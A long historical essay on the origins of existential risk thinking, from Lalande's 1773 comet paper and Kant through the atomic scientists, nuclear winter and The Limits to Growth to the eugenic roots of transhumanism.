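Historians disagree about what started the panic. *Comets Which Have Approached Nearest to the Earth*, a chapter of an 1877 book on comets, says that Lalande never read the paper aloud and that its title alone alarmed people. The *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, as quoted in a bookseller's description of Lalande's *Réflexions sur les Comètes qui peuvent approcher de la Terre*, says that he summarised the paper to the Academy without stressing how small the danger was. He quickly published the full text, but some people remained afraid.

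Ampollini (2018), a historian of science, regards the affair as one of the first times, perhaps the first, that French scholars discussed how to tell the public about a small probability. Lalande had called a collision "possible". To an astronomer that meant only that nothing ruled it out, but many Parisians thought it meant likely and close. Scholars also noticed that people responded more to the size of the disaster than to its probability, and that a calculated figure could make a remote danger seem more real.

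Lalande's study fits Moynihan's thesis well. It concerned a disaster nobody had witnessed, relied on physical laws, and gave the event no moral purpose. The panic fits less well, because the Parisians responded to a small probability by fixing a date for the end of the world, as believers in prophecy had often done. In 1773, apparently only a few astronomers and philosophers held the modern idea.

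Enlightenment thinkers did not always follow their own reasoning to its conclusion. In 1796 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that a small chance of a comet hitting the Earth accumulates over long periods. A chance of one in a million each year, for example, becomes about 63% over a million years. But Laplace was confident that civilisation would re-emerge after a collision.

### Kant and Condorcet

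None of these sciences could show that extinction would be a loss. Moynihan turns to philosophy to explain how people came to see it as one, above all to Immanuel Kant, whose *Critique of Pure Reason* appeared in 1781.

Moynihan takes from Kant the lesson that people should not let their moral wishes shape their theories of the world. Galileo made this mistake when he judged that an uninhabited world would be morally unjustifiable and concluded that there was no such world. The judgement that emptiness is wasteful is not evidence that a planet is inhabited.

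This separation also changes where values come from. For Kant, moral rules come from rational beings, not from nature, and bind those beings because they give the rules to themselves. Moynihan infers that if no rational beings were left, nature would not preserve the rules. He connects this with Kant's 1784 definition of enlightenment as people's escape from a self-inflicted immaturity in which they rely on others to think for them. On Moynihan's reading, a humanity that relies on the universe to preserve everything it values is immature in the same way.

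Kant still believed in inhabited planets, and wrote in the *Critique* that he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants. Hear This Idea's summary lists this remark with the old belief in a universe full of value. But by offering a bet, Kant admitted that he could be wrong, which is already a different attitude from Galileo's. He could also imagine humanity coming to a bad end, and warned in the 1790s that perpetual peace might arrive only "in the vast graveyard of the human race".

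The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician, described a future that humanity could lose. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while in hiding during the French Revolution, and it was published in 1795, after his death. In it he predicted growing equality between and within nations, better health and longer lives, with no fixed limit to improvement except how long the Earth would last. Aristotle, by contrast, had believed that people had already discovered almost everything useful, and had done so infinitely often, which would mean that extinction took away nothing new. In his timeline, Moynihan lists Condorcet among the first to have a notion of humanity's long-term potential, the term that Ord later put at the centre of his definition of existential risk.

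Condorcet fits this account only partly. He thought that progress might slow down but would never reverse unless the planet underwent some general upheaval. He therefore allowed for a natural catastrophe, but he was very confident that people would not ruin their own future. That confidence was a new reason not to worry, and it became very common in the nineteenth century.

### Did it really begin in the Enlightenment?

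The historian and philosopher Émile Torres dates the decisive changes later. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) traces the idea of human extinction back to the earliest Greek philosophers, and Torres agrees with Moynihan that ancient writers who foresaw the end of humanity did not think of it as final. But in the version of the argument published by Salon (2023), Torres places the first real break in the mid-nineteenth century and counts four abrupt shifts in how people in the West have thought about extinction, three of them in the past eighty years.

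Torres links the first of these breaks to the second law of thermodynamics, from which physicists concluded that the universe would eventually become unable to support life. Moynihan includes the discovery in his timeline, but thinks it had little effect because the predicted end was so far away.

Some of Moynihan's own evidence supports Torres. The geologist Charles Lyell accepted in the 1830s that many species had died out, but he expected them to return under the right conditions, and wrote that the iguanodon might reappear in the woods. Only in the late 1850s did he admit in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be the same for humans as for animals. The Enlightenment had not settled whether extinction was permanent if one of Europe's leading geologists still doubted it forty years after Cuvier.

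Moynihan can point to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills off humanity and the rest of nature carries on. Shelley wrote it well before physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics. The two historians disagree partly because Moynihan looks for the first people to express an idea, while Torres looks for the moment when it changed how a whole culture felt about its future. Moynihan even writes in his timeline that extinction did not seem a pressing danger until about 1950.

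However, their dates imply different origins for the field. If the important changes came from thermodynamics and nuclear weapons, the field owes more to modern physics and the Cold War than to Kant.

The Enlightenment project and the modern field also look more like two projects than one, because nearly everyone abandoned the work for a hundred years in between. From the 1830s most geologists and astronomers preferred to explain change by slow, steady processes rather than catastrophes, and Moynihan says that this obstructed research on large disasters for more than a century. After Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, many readers assumed that evolution meant improvement, and worried more about humanity degenerating than about it dying out.

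*Scientific progress could result in human extinction* (Moynihan, 2019) describes the stories of the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky. In 1827 Odoevsky imagined giant machines that would drive off an approaching comet. In *The Last Suicide* (1844), overpopulation and exhausted resources make life so miserable that a demagogue persuades humanity to gather all its weapons and blow up the planet. Moynihan believes Odoevsky was the first to suggest that humans might destroy themselves with their own technology. Later in the century, the British philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, failing to prevent extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime, and Russian thinkers proposed that humanity settle in space to survive.

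These examples show that a few novelists and philosophers kept the idea alive, but a continuous project would require later workers to take something from earlier ones. There are some links. During the Cold War, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used Byron's poem "Darkness", written in the sunless summer of 1816, to convey what a nuclear winter would be like. Bostrom has traced transhumanism back to the Enlightenment. If he is right, the Enlightenment is connected to his 2002 paper through transhumanism. It would then be a distant ancestor of the field and would not explain why the field formed when it did.

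### The argument from reason to survival

Moynihan's philosophical claim does not depend on the dates. He spreads the argument over several works, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Values exist only as long as there are agents who uphold them.
2. No law of nature protects those agents or guarantees that others will replace them.
3. Anyone committed to reason is therefore committed to its survival.
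4. So reducing existential risk is part of governing ourselves by reason.

RealClearBooks' *The End of Us* (2020) states the idea behind the last two steps: "to be a rational actor is to be a responsible actor", and responsible people acknowledge the risks they face.

Many philosophers would reject the opening step. A wounded animal's pain seems bad even if no reasoning being is left to think so. Some philosophers also believe that moral truths, like mathematical ones, do not depend on anybody accepting them. Moynihan could instead make the weaker claim that without rational agents, nobody could act on moral reasons, for example by helping a suffering animal. This claim is much harder to deny and is probably enough for the rest of the argument.

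The evidence for the claim about nature is good. Evolution has no known tendency to produce human-like intelligence, and the fossil record contains no case of an extinct species that evolved a second time. But even if nature does not guarantee intelligence, there may be other reasoners elsewhere in the universe, in which case human extinction would not be the end of reason. Moynihan answers that nobody knows whether they exist, and that it would be rash to gamble on it. That is fair, although the more probable other reasoners are, the less the survival of reason depends on humans.

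The argument also gives humans no special protection. Kant thought that the moral law applies to every rational being, whatever its species. If intelligent machines replaced humanity and reasoned as well as we do, reason would survive, and Moynihan's argument would give no grounds for objecting. The argument therefore fits Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk well, since they are not limited to our species either. Moynihan told Wiblin that in the book he had attached too much unique significance to humanity. Most people, though, would object to their children being replaced, however rational the replacements were, because they care about particular people, which a concern for reason in general does not capture.

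If only reason mattered, it would be acceptable to destroy every forest and every other animal to save reason. A defender of this view can avoid that conclusion by saying that reasoners should value other things too, but then the survival of reason is one aim among several, and the others may outweigh it.

The step from being committed to reason to being committed to its survival is the weakest. A judge committed to fair trials wants every trial to be fair, but she need not want trials to continue for ever. Similarly, someone can accept that rational beings must be treated with respect without accepting that there must always be some. Kant's own ethics points in this direction, since his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) treats rational nature as something we must never act against, not as something we should produce more of.

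Moynihan has a better reply to this than the one in the four steps. People who reason know that they may be wrong, including about what is worth doing. Earlier generations made serious moral mistakes that only later ones could correct. Extinction would permanently end the search for the right answer, so anyone who wants to find that answer has a reason to keep the search going, whereas the judge has no comparable reason to want more crime.

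But this is still only one reason among others. Breathable air is a precondition of everything people do, yet nobody concludes that protecting it should always come before all other duties. How much effort a precondition deserves depends on how badly it is threatened and how much the effort would help. Moynihan's argument therefore cannot settle whether to spend the next million pounds on asteroid detection or on malaria without estimates of the probabilities.

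An overriding duty to ensure the survival of reason would also conflict with Kant's ethics. It could justify killing innocent people whenever that made extinction less likely, and Kant forbids using people merely as a means. So a consistent Kantian can take existential risk seriously but cannot treat reducing it as the supreme goal.

### Whose survival?

The word "ourselves" in the last step is also a problem, because a person who governs herself by reason makes her own decisions, but humanity has no single mind that could do the same. Højme (2019) argues in *Whose Survival?* that talk of saving humanity hides the people it leaves out. The paper criticises Bostrom's transhumanism and predates Moynihan's book by a year, but much of its criticism applies to that book too.

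Højme relies on *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), by the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. They argued that the Enlightenment tried to free people from myth and fear by making everything knowable and calculable. In their view, it became a myth itself as it came to treat calculation as an unquestionable authority and to ignore or suppress whatever did not fit its general concepts.

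Højme finds both faults in Bostrom. Bostrom's calculation counts all the future people whose lives extinction would prevent, and it always makes existential risk the top priority. Højme calls this a numbers game. The general concept is "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes beings who may exist in the far future but draws attention away from people alive now. Højme borrows from the philosopher Judith Butler the idea that societies treat some lives as "ungrievable", meaning that hardly anyone would count their loss as a loss.

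Højme illustrates this with a scenario in which an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and the only hope is to send a few spacecraft to found a colony. He expects the seats would go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected. He points out that governments in the Cold War planned to save officials and royalty first.

He is probably right about the seats. But in his example almost everyone dies, which is what existential risk researchers hope to avoid. If engineers could deflect the asteroid, they would save the poor along with everybody else. The objection is stronger against plans to preserve a small remnant of humanity than against efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

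Moynihan's argument does not depend on how many people might live in future, so the complaint about numbers does not affect it, but the complaint about the general concept does, because he needs a single "we" that takes responsibility for itself. Moynihan admits that Enlightenment thinkers often extended their universal principles only to some people, with criminal results, but he sees this as a failure to live up to a sound ideal. Højme, following Adorno and Horkheimer, argues that the ideal itself produces the exclusion. The Cold War plans do not show which of them is right, since rulers were saving themselves first long before anyone spoke of universal humanity.

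### An Enlightenment defender who disagreed

A more practical difficulty is that the psychologist Steven Pinker rejected much of the field's thinking in his chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The book is a long defence of reason, science and progress, so on Moynihan's account he should have been an ally of the field.

Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes Pinker's case at length. Pinker argued that we cannot rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so the probability someone gives for a very rare catastrophe mostly reflects how confident they feel. He thought such figures tend to be too high because vivid and negative possibilities come to mind easily. He also worried about the effect of constant warnings. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected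 our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

Pinker compared modern warnings to the long tradition of religious prophecy and cited the millennium bug as a recent false alarm. Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction is useful here because a prophet claims to know what will happen, whereas Lalande gave reasons that other astronomers could check. Still, the events of 1773 suggest that the public may not notice the difference.

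In reply, Torres checked the pages that Pinker cited for the claim that estimates are too high, and found that they did not mention the biases in question. Torres also notes a bias in the other direction, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, which makes our survival so far less reassuring than it seems. Torres then cites an informal survey of experts by the Oxford institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction before 2100 was 19%. This reply is less convincing, because the survey answers are also statements of personal confidence and so cannot answer Pinker's objection.

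Pinker's position in 2018 was at least consistent. He could accept that humanity is responsible for its own future and still think its attention belonged elsewhere, because the four steps contain no probabilities. He did concede that "very bad things can happen". Torres replies that this is enough to justify modest spending on finding out how to prevent them. That argument supports much less than an overriding duty, and it does not depend on the 19% figure.

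## The account from scientists' warnings and the postwar study of the future

Torres dates the largest change in thinking about extinction to the past eighty years. If that is right, the field may have begun less with Kant than with the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned the public about it, and with the planners who tried to study a war that had never happened. On this account, Bostrom's 2002 paper gave a new name to work that others had been doing since 1945, and in one case since 1902.

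### Wells's science of the future

In late January 1902 the novelist H. G. Wells lectured at the Royal Institution in London. The Spectator (1902) reported that he wanted serious men of science to act as prophets. In the lecture, printed as *The Discovery of the Future* (1913), Wells said that until about 1800 people knew almost nothing of the time before written history. Geologists then reconstructed it from fossils and bands of rock that had always been there. Wells thought that if geologists could reason back from effects to causes, others could reason forward from causes to effects.

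Wells knew that people are harder to predict than planets, but he expected large populations to be predictable in the way a heap of sand is. When a cart tips out a load of sand, anyone can describe the shape the heap will take, even though nobody can say where a single grain will land. He admitted that Napoleon seems to spoil the comparison, since one leader appears to change what many other people do and one odd grain doesn't change how the others fall. He answered that the world would have been much the same without Napoleon. That answer became harder to defend once a few leaders could start a nuclear war.

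Towards the end of the lecture, Wells listed ways humanity might perish, including a collision with a mass from space, poison from a comet, and a disease that killed everyone instead of the 10% to 20% who had died in earlier plagues. He said science could not rule any of these out, but he did not believe in them because he believed in "the greatness of human destiny". He described this belief as an act of faith, and it led him to exclude extinction from the science of the future he had called for. He also looked forward to a "deliberate improvement of the blood and character of the race", so he belongs to the history of eugenics as well.

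Wells's influence on the physicists was unusually direct. His novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs decades before anyone could build one. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port.

### The atomic scientists

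In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) describe a group at the University of Chicago that had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The group helped to advance the Franck report of June 1945, which predicted a dangerous arms race and opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to educate the public, because its members thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure.

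In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight for the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The editor moved the hand to three minutes in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the clock has been a public sign of how close humanity is to destroying itself ever since. It stood at 17 minutes in 1991, after the Cold War. In January 2026 the magazine's board set it at 85 seconds, the closest yet (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

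A board of experts sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement, and its minutes do not correspond to probabilities. The clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before anyone reconsidered the setting. The board now also considers climate change, biotechnology and AI, so a reading from 2026 is hardly comparable with one from 1953.

The scientists' best-known warning began as a BBC broadcast by the philosopher Bertrand Russell on 23 December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Russell turned it into a joint statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Einstein signed a week before he died. The eleven signatories wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if bombs killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow, but that radioactive dust from a war with many hydrogen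 bombs might kill everybody. They stressed that none of the experts thought this was certain, but that nobody could rule it out. The distinction between a disaster the world could recover from and one that killed everybody became central to existential risk research half a century later.

The signatories wanted to abolish war because they thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would not be enough. They argued that both sides would start making the bombs again as soon as fighting broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime.

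Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat followed the manifesto with the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. The participants met in private and as individuals, but many advised their governments, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a history on the Nobel Prize's website. Beard and Bronson credit the meetings with laying vital groundwork for the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Russell also helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100. The Committee's members broke the law in protest, a tactic Russell supported because he thought newspapers were losing interest in lawful demonstrations.

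It is hard to say how much all this achieved. President Kennedy predicted that there might be 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but only ten states have ever built the weapons. Beard and Bronson count this as evidence that policies can reduce the risk. But the superpowers had their own reasons for keeping the bomb from other countries, and Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin* for years, had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

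### Kahn and the scenario

Military planners were studying the same war with very different aims. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician, joined the American think tank RAND in the late 1940s. In a 1957 survey of planning methods, he and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished two kinds of uncertainty (Fosbrook, 2017, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*). Planners can calculate "statistical" uncertainty, which comes from random variation, such as how many missiles out of a hundred will fail. "Real" uncertainty remains after any calculation because people start from different assumptions and want different things.

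Kahn used scenarios, detailed stories about how a situation might arise, to deal with real uncertainty. The writer of a scenario has to work out each step that could lead to the situation, and what each of the people involved could do at that step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) and Anthony Wiener gave several reasons for using scenarios, including that they make analysts deal with details they would otherwise avoid and supply artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. They denied that scenarios were predictions. They also warned against considering only plausible ones, since many real events seem plausible only because they happened. An example that few people knew about until 2002 comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use a nuclear weapon and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, stopped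 him.

Bostrom later warned that an imagined future can seem plausible because it makes a good story. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, yet every added detail makes the story more vivid. Scenarios are good for finding possibilities that planners have missed, but they don't show how likely those possibilities are.

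Kahn became notorious for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in which he argued that a country could survive a nuclear war and should prepare for one. He tabulated how long the American economy might take to recover from different death tolls, ranging from one year after two million deaths to a century after 160 million. The book appalled many readers, but existential risk researchers also ask, as Kahn did, how bad a catastrophe would be and whether the survivors could rebuild.

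### *The Limits to Growth*

Biologists also issued warnings. Rachel Carson wrote in *Silent Spring* (1962) that chemical contamination was, along with nuclear war, the central problem of the age. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned that overpopulation could starve hundreds of millions of people. Famine on that scale did not follow, largely because harvests grew faster than the Ehrlichs had expected.

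*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more ambitious. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. The team built a computer model of the world around five quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Some of these are stocks, amounts that build up or run down over time, like water in a bath.

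Feedback loops change the stocks. A larger population has more children, which makes it grow further, while deaths reduce it. A population growing at 2.1% a year, roughly the rate in 1970, doubles in about 33 years. Industrial capital grows through investment and shrinks as machines wear out. The loops also affect one another, since industry supplies farms with fertiliser and machinery but uses up resources and pollutes the land. Pollution can go on doing damage for years after people stop producing it, and because of such delays, growth can carry the system past a limit before anyone notices.

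The team ran the model to 2100 under different assumptions. The table gives the main results.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| No major change in policy | Resources become costly to extract, industry shrinks, and then food and population fall |
| Twice the resources | Growth lasts longer, but pollution cuts food production and the population falls |
| Much better technology and birth control | Several problems build up together and growth still ends before 2100 |
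| Stable population and capital from 1975, with better technology | A fairly prosperous world that lasts to 2100 |
| The same policies from 2000 | Shortages return before 2100 |

In the run without policy changes, industry has to spend more and more of its capital on getting the remaining resources, until too little capital is left to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output then falls, farms lose their supplies, and the death rate rises.

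Economists objected that the model had no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle it or find a substitute. Researchers at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that small but continuous improvements in technology could postpone the collapse in the model indefinitely. The model's result therefore depended heavily on how fast technology could improve, which nobody knew.

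Later comparisons with data have been more favourable to the model than its first critics were. Graham Turner found in 2008 that the figures for 1970 to 2000 followed the run without policy changes quite closely. Gaya Herrington, using newer data in 2021, found the best match with the runs that assumed twice the resources or much better technology, and the worst with the run that produced a stable world. Growth stops fairly soon in both of the best-matching runs, but only the one with twice the resources leads to a steep collapse.

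The runs differ little until about 2020, so comparing them with data up to then can show that the model described growth well, but not that it is right about the decline. Even in the worst run, billions of people are still alive in 2100, so it does not describe an extinction.

### Nuclear winter

Kahn and the signatories of the manifesto had considered blast and radiation the main dangers of nuclear war. By the early 1980s some scientists feared smoke more. They drew partly on work by Luis and Walter Alvarez, who proposed in 1980 that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs by blocking sunlight. In December 1983 Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. Turco called the result "nuclear winter".

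The argument is a chain, and each link has to hold:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities alight, and burning fuel, plastics and asphalt give off black soot.
2. The heat of the largest fires carries soot high into the air. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it further, into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out.
3. The soot spreads around the hemisphere and absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground.
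4. The land cools, rainfall declines, and frosts shorten the growing season.
5. Harvests fail in many countries at once, and most of the people who starve live far from any explosion.

For a war of several thousand megatons, the team calculated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could have this effect if the targets were cities. The smoke might then reach an average optical depth of 2, letting through only about 14% of direct light from an overhead sun.

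In October 1983, before the journal published the paper, Sagan wrote in the magazine *Parade* that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". Beard and Torres report that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later called Sagan a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons. This suggests that the warning reached Gorbachev, though a politician's compliment is not strong evidence of what changed policy.

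The first calculation used a model of a single column of air, without oceans or winds. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter. They thought extinction very unlikely, though they still expected many people to starve. Sagan also lost credibility after warning in 1991 that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across a large region, because the smoke stayed too low to do so.

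The nuclear winter hypothesis regained support once researchers had better climate models. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They found that the world would cool by 7°C to 8°C on average and still be about 4°C colder ten years later. This cooling was less extreme than the 1983 estimates but lasted much longer. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used such results in models of crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war of this size.

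Most of the remaining dispute is about the first two links. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to have much effect. Robock and others replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Both sides use respectable models, so the result depends mainly on what the cities contain and how it burns.

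Work in 2025 did not settle this. Crop modellers at Pennsylvania State University calculated that the world's maize harvest could fall by about 80% after the largest nuclear war they modelled, but they took the amount of soot as given. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the whole causal chain that year and found large uncertainties at every step. A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

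A war that killed five billion people would pass every threshold for a global catastrophe. Many of the survivors would probably be in places such as Australia and New Zealand. The war would be an existential catastrophe only if they could never rebuild, and climate models cannot be used to determine that.

### Anders, Arendt and Jonas

Three German-Jewish philosophers who had studied with Martin Heidegger asked what the new weapons and machines meant for ethics. Günther Anders, in a 1956 book whose title means roughly *The Obsolescence of Humankind*, described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Utopians imagine a world they cannot make, but Anders thought we have the opposite problem, because we can make a bomb that kills millions but cannot picture or mourn millions of deaths. Someone who would be horrified to kill one person can therefore help destroy a city without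 feeling much. He concluded that people have a duty to expand their imagination to match their power.

It is doubtful that imagination can do this, but Anders's point explains why the size of a catastrophe does not by itself move people to prevent it. It also gives scenarios a moral use beyond their analytical one.

Hannah Arendt was more concerned than Anders with who decides. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she wrote that scientists had begun to set off natural processes they could neither foresee nor undo, much as people in politics set off events beyond their control. She argued that whether to use such powers was a political question, which neither scientists nor professional politicians should settle alone. Her argument is a challenge to Pugwash, where experts and government advisers met in private, and it applies equally to existential risk researchers who brief officials.

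Hans Jonas's work came closest to the later field. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that older ethics dealt with people near one another in space and time, while modern technology could affect all future life. He proposed a new duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He held that this is a duty to ensure that humanity exists, not one owed to particular unborn people, who do not exist and have no rights yet.

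Jonas added that in uncertain cases the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one. He reasoned that people may gamble with their own property, but nobody may stake the existence of everyone else, however attractive the prize. Suppose a new technology has a 99% chance of making the future ten times as valuable and a 1% chance of ending it. The expected value is 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 times the value of the future without the technology. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore go ahead, but Jonas would refuse because of the 1% chance.

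Jonas's rule is hard to apply when both choices have a bad prognosis. Giving up nuclear power, for example, avoids one danger but may worsen climate change. To choose, people have to estimate which disaster is more likely, and Jonas had hoped to make such estimates unnecessary.

### What the later field kept

The case that existential risk research grew out of the work of scientists and planners is based partly on people's careers. Rees, for example, took part in the Pugwash conferences and later helped to found the Cambridge centre. The field's methods are stronger evidence. According to Beard and Torres, early existential risk researchers largely fell back on the approach of the concerned scientists, who traced a chain from a cause to a catastrophe and looked for a place to break it. Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection sorts its chapters in this way. Researchers also continued the practice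 of taking warnings directly to governments.

It is less certain that the field took its use of scenarios from the postwar study of the future. Bostrom's 2002 paper has "scenarios" in its subtitle, and the Cambridge centre runs scenario exercises. But the method had spread from RAND to companies such as Shell long before 2002, so researchers could have learned it almost anywhere.

*The Limits to Growth* modelled in 1972 how several dangers act on one another. Existential risk researchers did not at first adopt this method, the most sophisticated of the earlier tools, and mostly studied one danger at a time.

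The field also gave up much of the earlier politics. Disarmament was one of Russell's aims, but it is now one possible policy among many. Pugwash still aims to eliminate nuclear weapons. By contrast, Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger, as cited by Jehn and colleagues, calculated in 2018 how many warheads a country needs and concluded that 100 are enough to deter an attack. The break is not complete, however. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter supporting the UN's negotiations on a nuclear ban.

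Attitudes to preparation have also changed. Concerned scientists often opposed civil defence and similar measures because they doubted these would work and feared they would make people less determined to prevent the disaster. Denkenberger's research on food after a catastrophe is closer to Kahn's work than to Pugwash in this respect, although Denkenberger wants to save lives in any country rather than win a war.

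Existential risk research breaks most sharply with Jonas. Scientists have sometimes limited their own research, as molecular biologists did at Asilomar in 1975, and Jonas wanted such restraint wherever technology might put humanity at stake. Bostrom also fears new technology, but he counts a permanent failure to develop it as an existential catastrophe. Nothing in the scientists' warnings explains that view, so this account is incomplete without another source for it.

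Few researchers seem to have noticed what they had left out. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) argues that the field makes hardly any use of history and political theory, and that its members therefore think they are almost alone with their concerns. As late as 2017, Rees wrote that only "a small community of serious thinkers" had seriously addressed existential risks. This was a surprising claim from a veteran of Pugwash, given how many people had worked on nuclear war alone since 1945.

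### Why nuclear war has no cluster

Nuclear war forms no cluster in the existential risk literature, which is odd if the field grew out of scientists' warnings about the bomb. Researchers who studied nuclear war already had their own field and did not need Bostrom's vocabulary.

That cannot be the whole explanation because, as Jehn and colleagues point out, scientists have studied climate change for about as long as nuclear war, and climate change does form a cluster. One likely difference is that so many people in so many disciplines now write about climate change that some were bound to adopt the new terms. Another may be that effective altruists advised people to work on neglected problems. A young researcher who followed that advice in 2015 had good reason to choose AI over nuclear war, which specialists had studied for seventy years.

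The separation limits both groups. People who model nuclear winter usually go no further than estimating deaths, while existential risk researchers ask whether the survivors could recover but often lack the specialists' knowledge of weapons and fires. Some research now combines the two approaches, including a 2024 study by Blouin and colleagues of how a nuclear war would destroy industry, which they treat as a global catastrophic risk.

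## The account from transhumanism and eugenics

Bostrom holds that never developing certain technologies would be a catastrophe. Critics of the field argue that he got this idea from transhumanism, and that it came to transhumanism from eugenics.

The critics' case is strongest when it concerns ideas rather than the character of the people who held them. Many British eugenicists of the 1920s believed that humanity was in danger, that science had given experts the means to direct evolution, and that experts owed it to future generations to do so. The critics say that transhumanists in 2000 believed nearly the same thing, with genetic engineering and AI in place of selective breeding. If so, the field's central concept would contain an old preference for a superior kind of human, and anyone who used it to study asteroids or viruses would adopt that preference without noticing.

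It is easy to document that the two groups had similar ideas. It is harder to show that one group got them from the other, and harder still to show that those ideas affect what researchers do today.

### Eugenicists who feared extinction

Harper traces the early history in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Darwin had explained extinction as an ordinary result of slow changes, and Harper argues that this let people treat it as a long-term risk and plan against it. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement with a book in 1883. Many of his British followers feared that civilisation would decay because the poor had more children than the educated. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby declared that "eugenics is going to save the world". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself if it did not adopt eugenics. Some of these writers were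 vicious; in a 1928 lecture, the doctor Charles Bond compared the poor to "parasitic cancer cells".

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had more complicated views on eugenics. Harper quotes a claim in Haldane's *Daedalus* (1924) that growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Haldane attributed the claim to an imaginary and rather stupid student of the future, so it doesn't quite state his own view. But Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, an essay on the politics of transhumanism, quote him writing in his own voice in 1932 that eugenics should keep the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. He also attacked most eugenicists for using bad biology to justify inequalities of class and race.

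In 1929 Haldane's friend, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, predicted that people would replace their organs with machine parts, link their brains into shared minds and settle in space. The novelist Olaf Stapledon talked on the radio in 1931 about remaking humanity through eugenics, and warned that an accident might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man".

The same people wrote about eugenics, human extinction and the far future, but this does not show that concern about extinction came from eugenics. Eugenics was so popular among British intellectuals between the wars that almost any idea of the period had eugenicists among its supporters. Ronald Fisher, who asked in 1926 whether eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying, also invented many of the statistical methods that scientists still use, and using them does not make someone a eugenicist.

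### From Huxley to the Extropians

The later part of this lineage is better documented. According to Bell and Taillandier, Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, while still campaigning for eugenics and population control. In 1973 the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, proposed that a world centre should select reproductive cells to "decrease the quantity and increase the quality of newborn life". In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, two students in California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. More's followers, the Extropians, wanted people to be freed from biological limits by technology and from the state by markets. In 1998 a group of them, including Bostrom, founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views.

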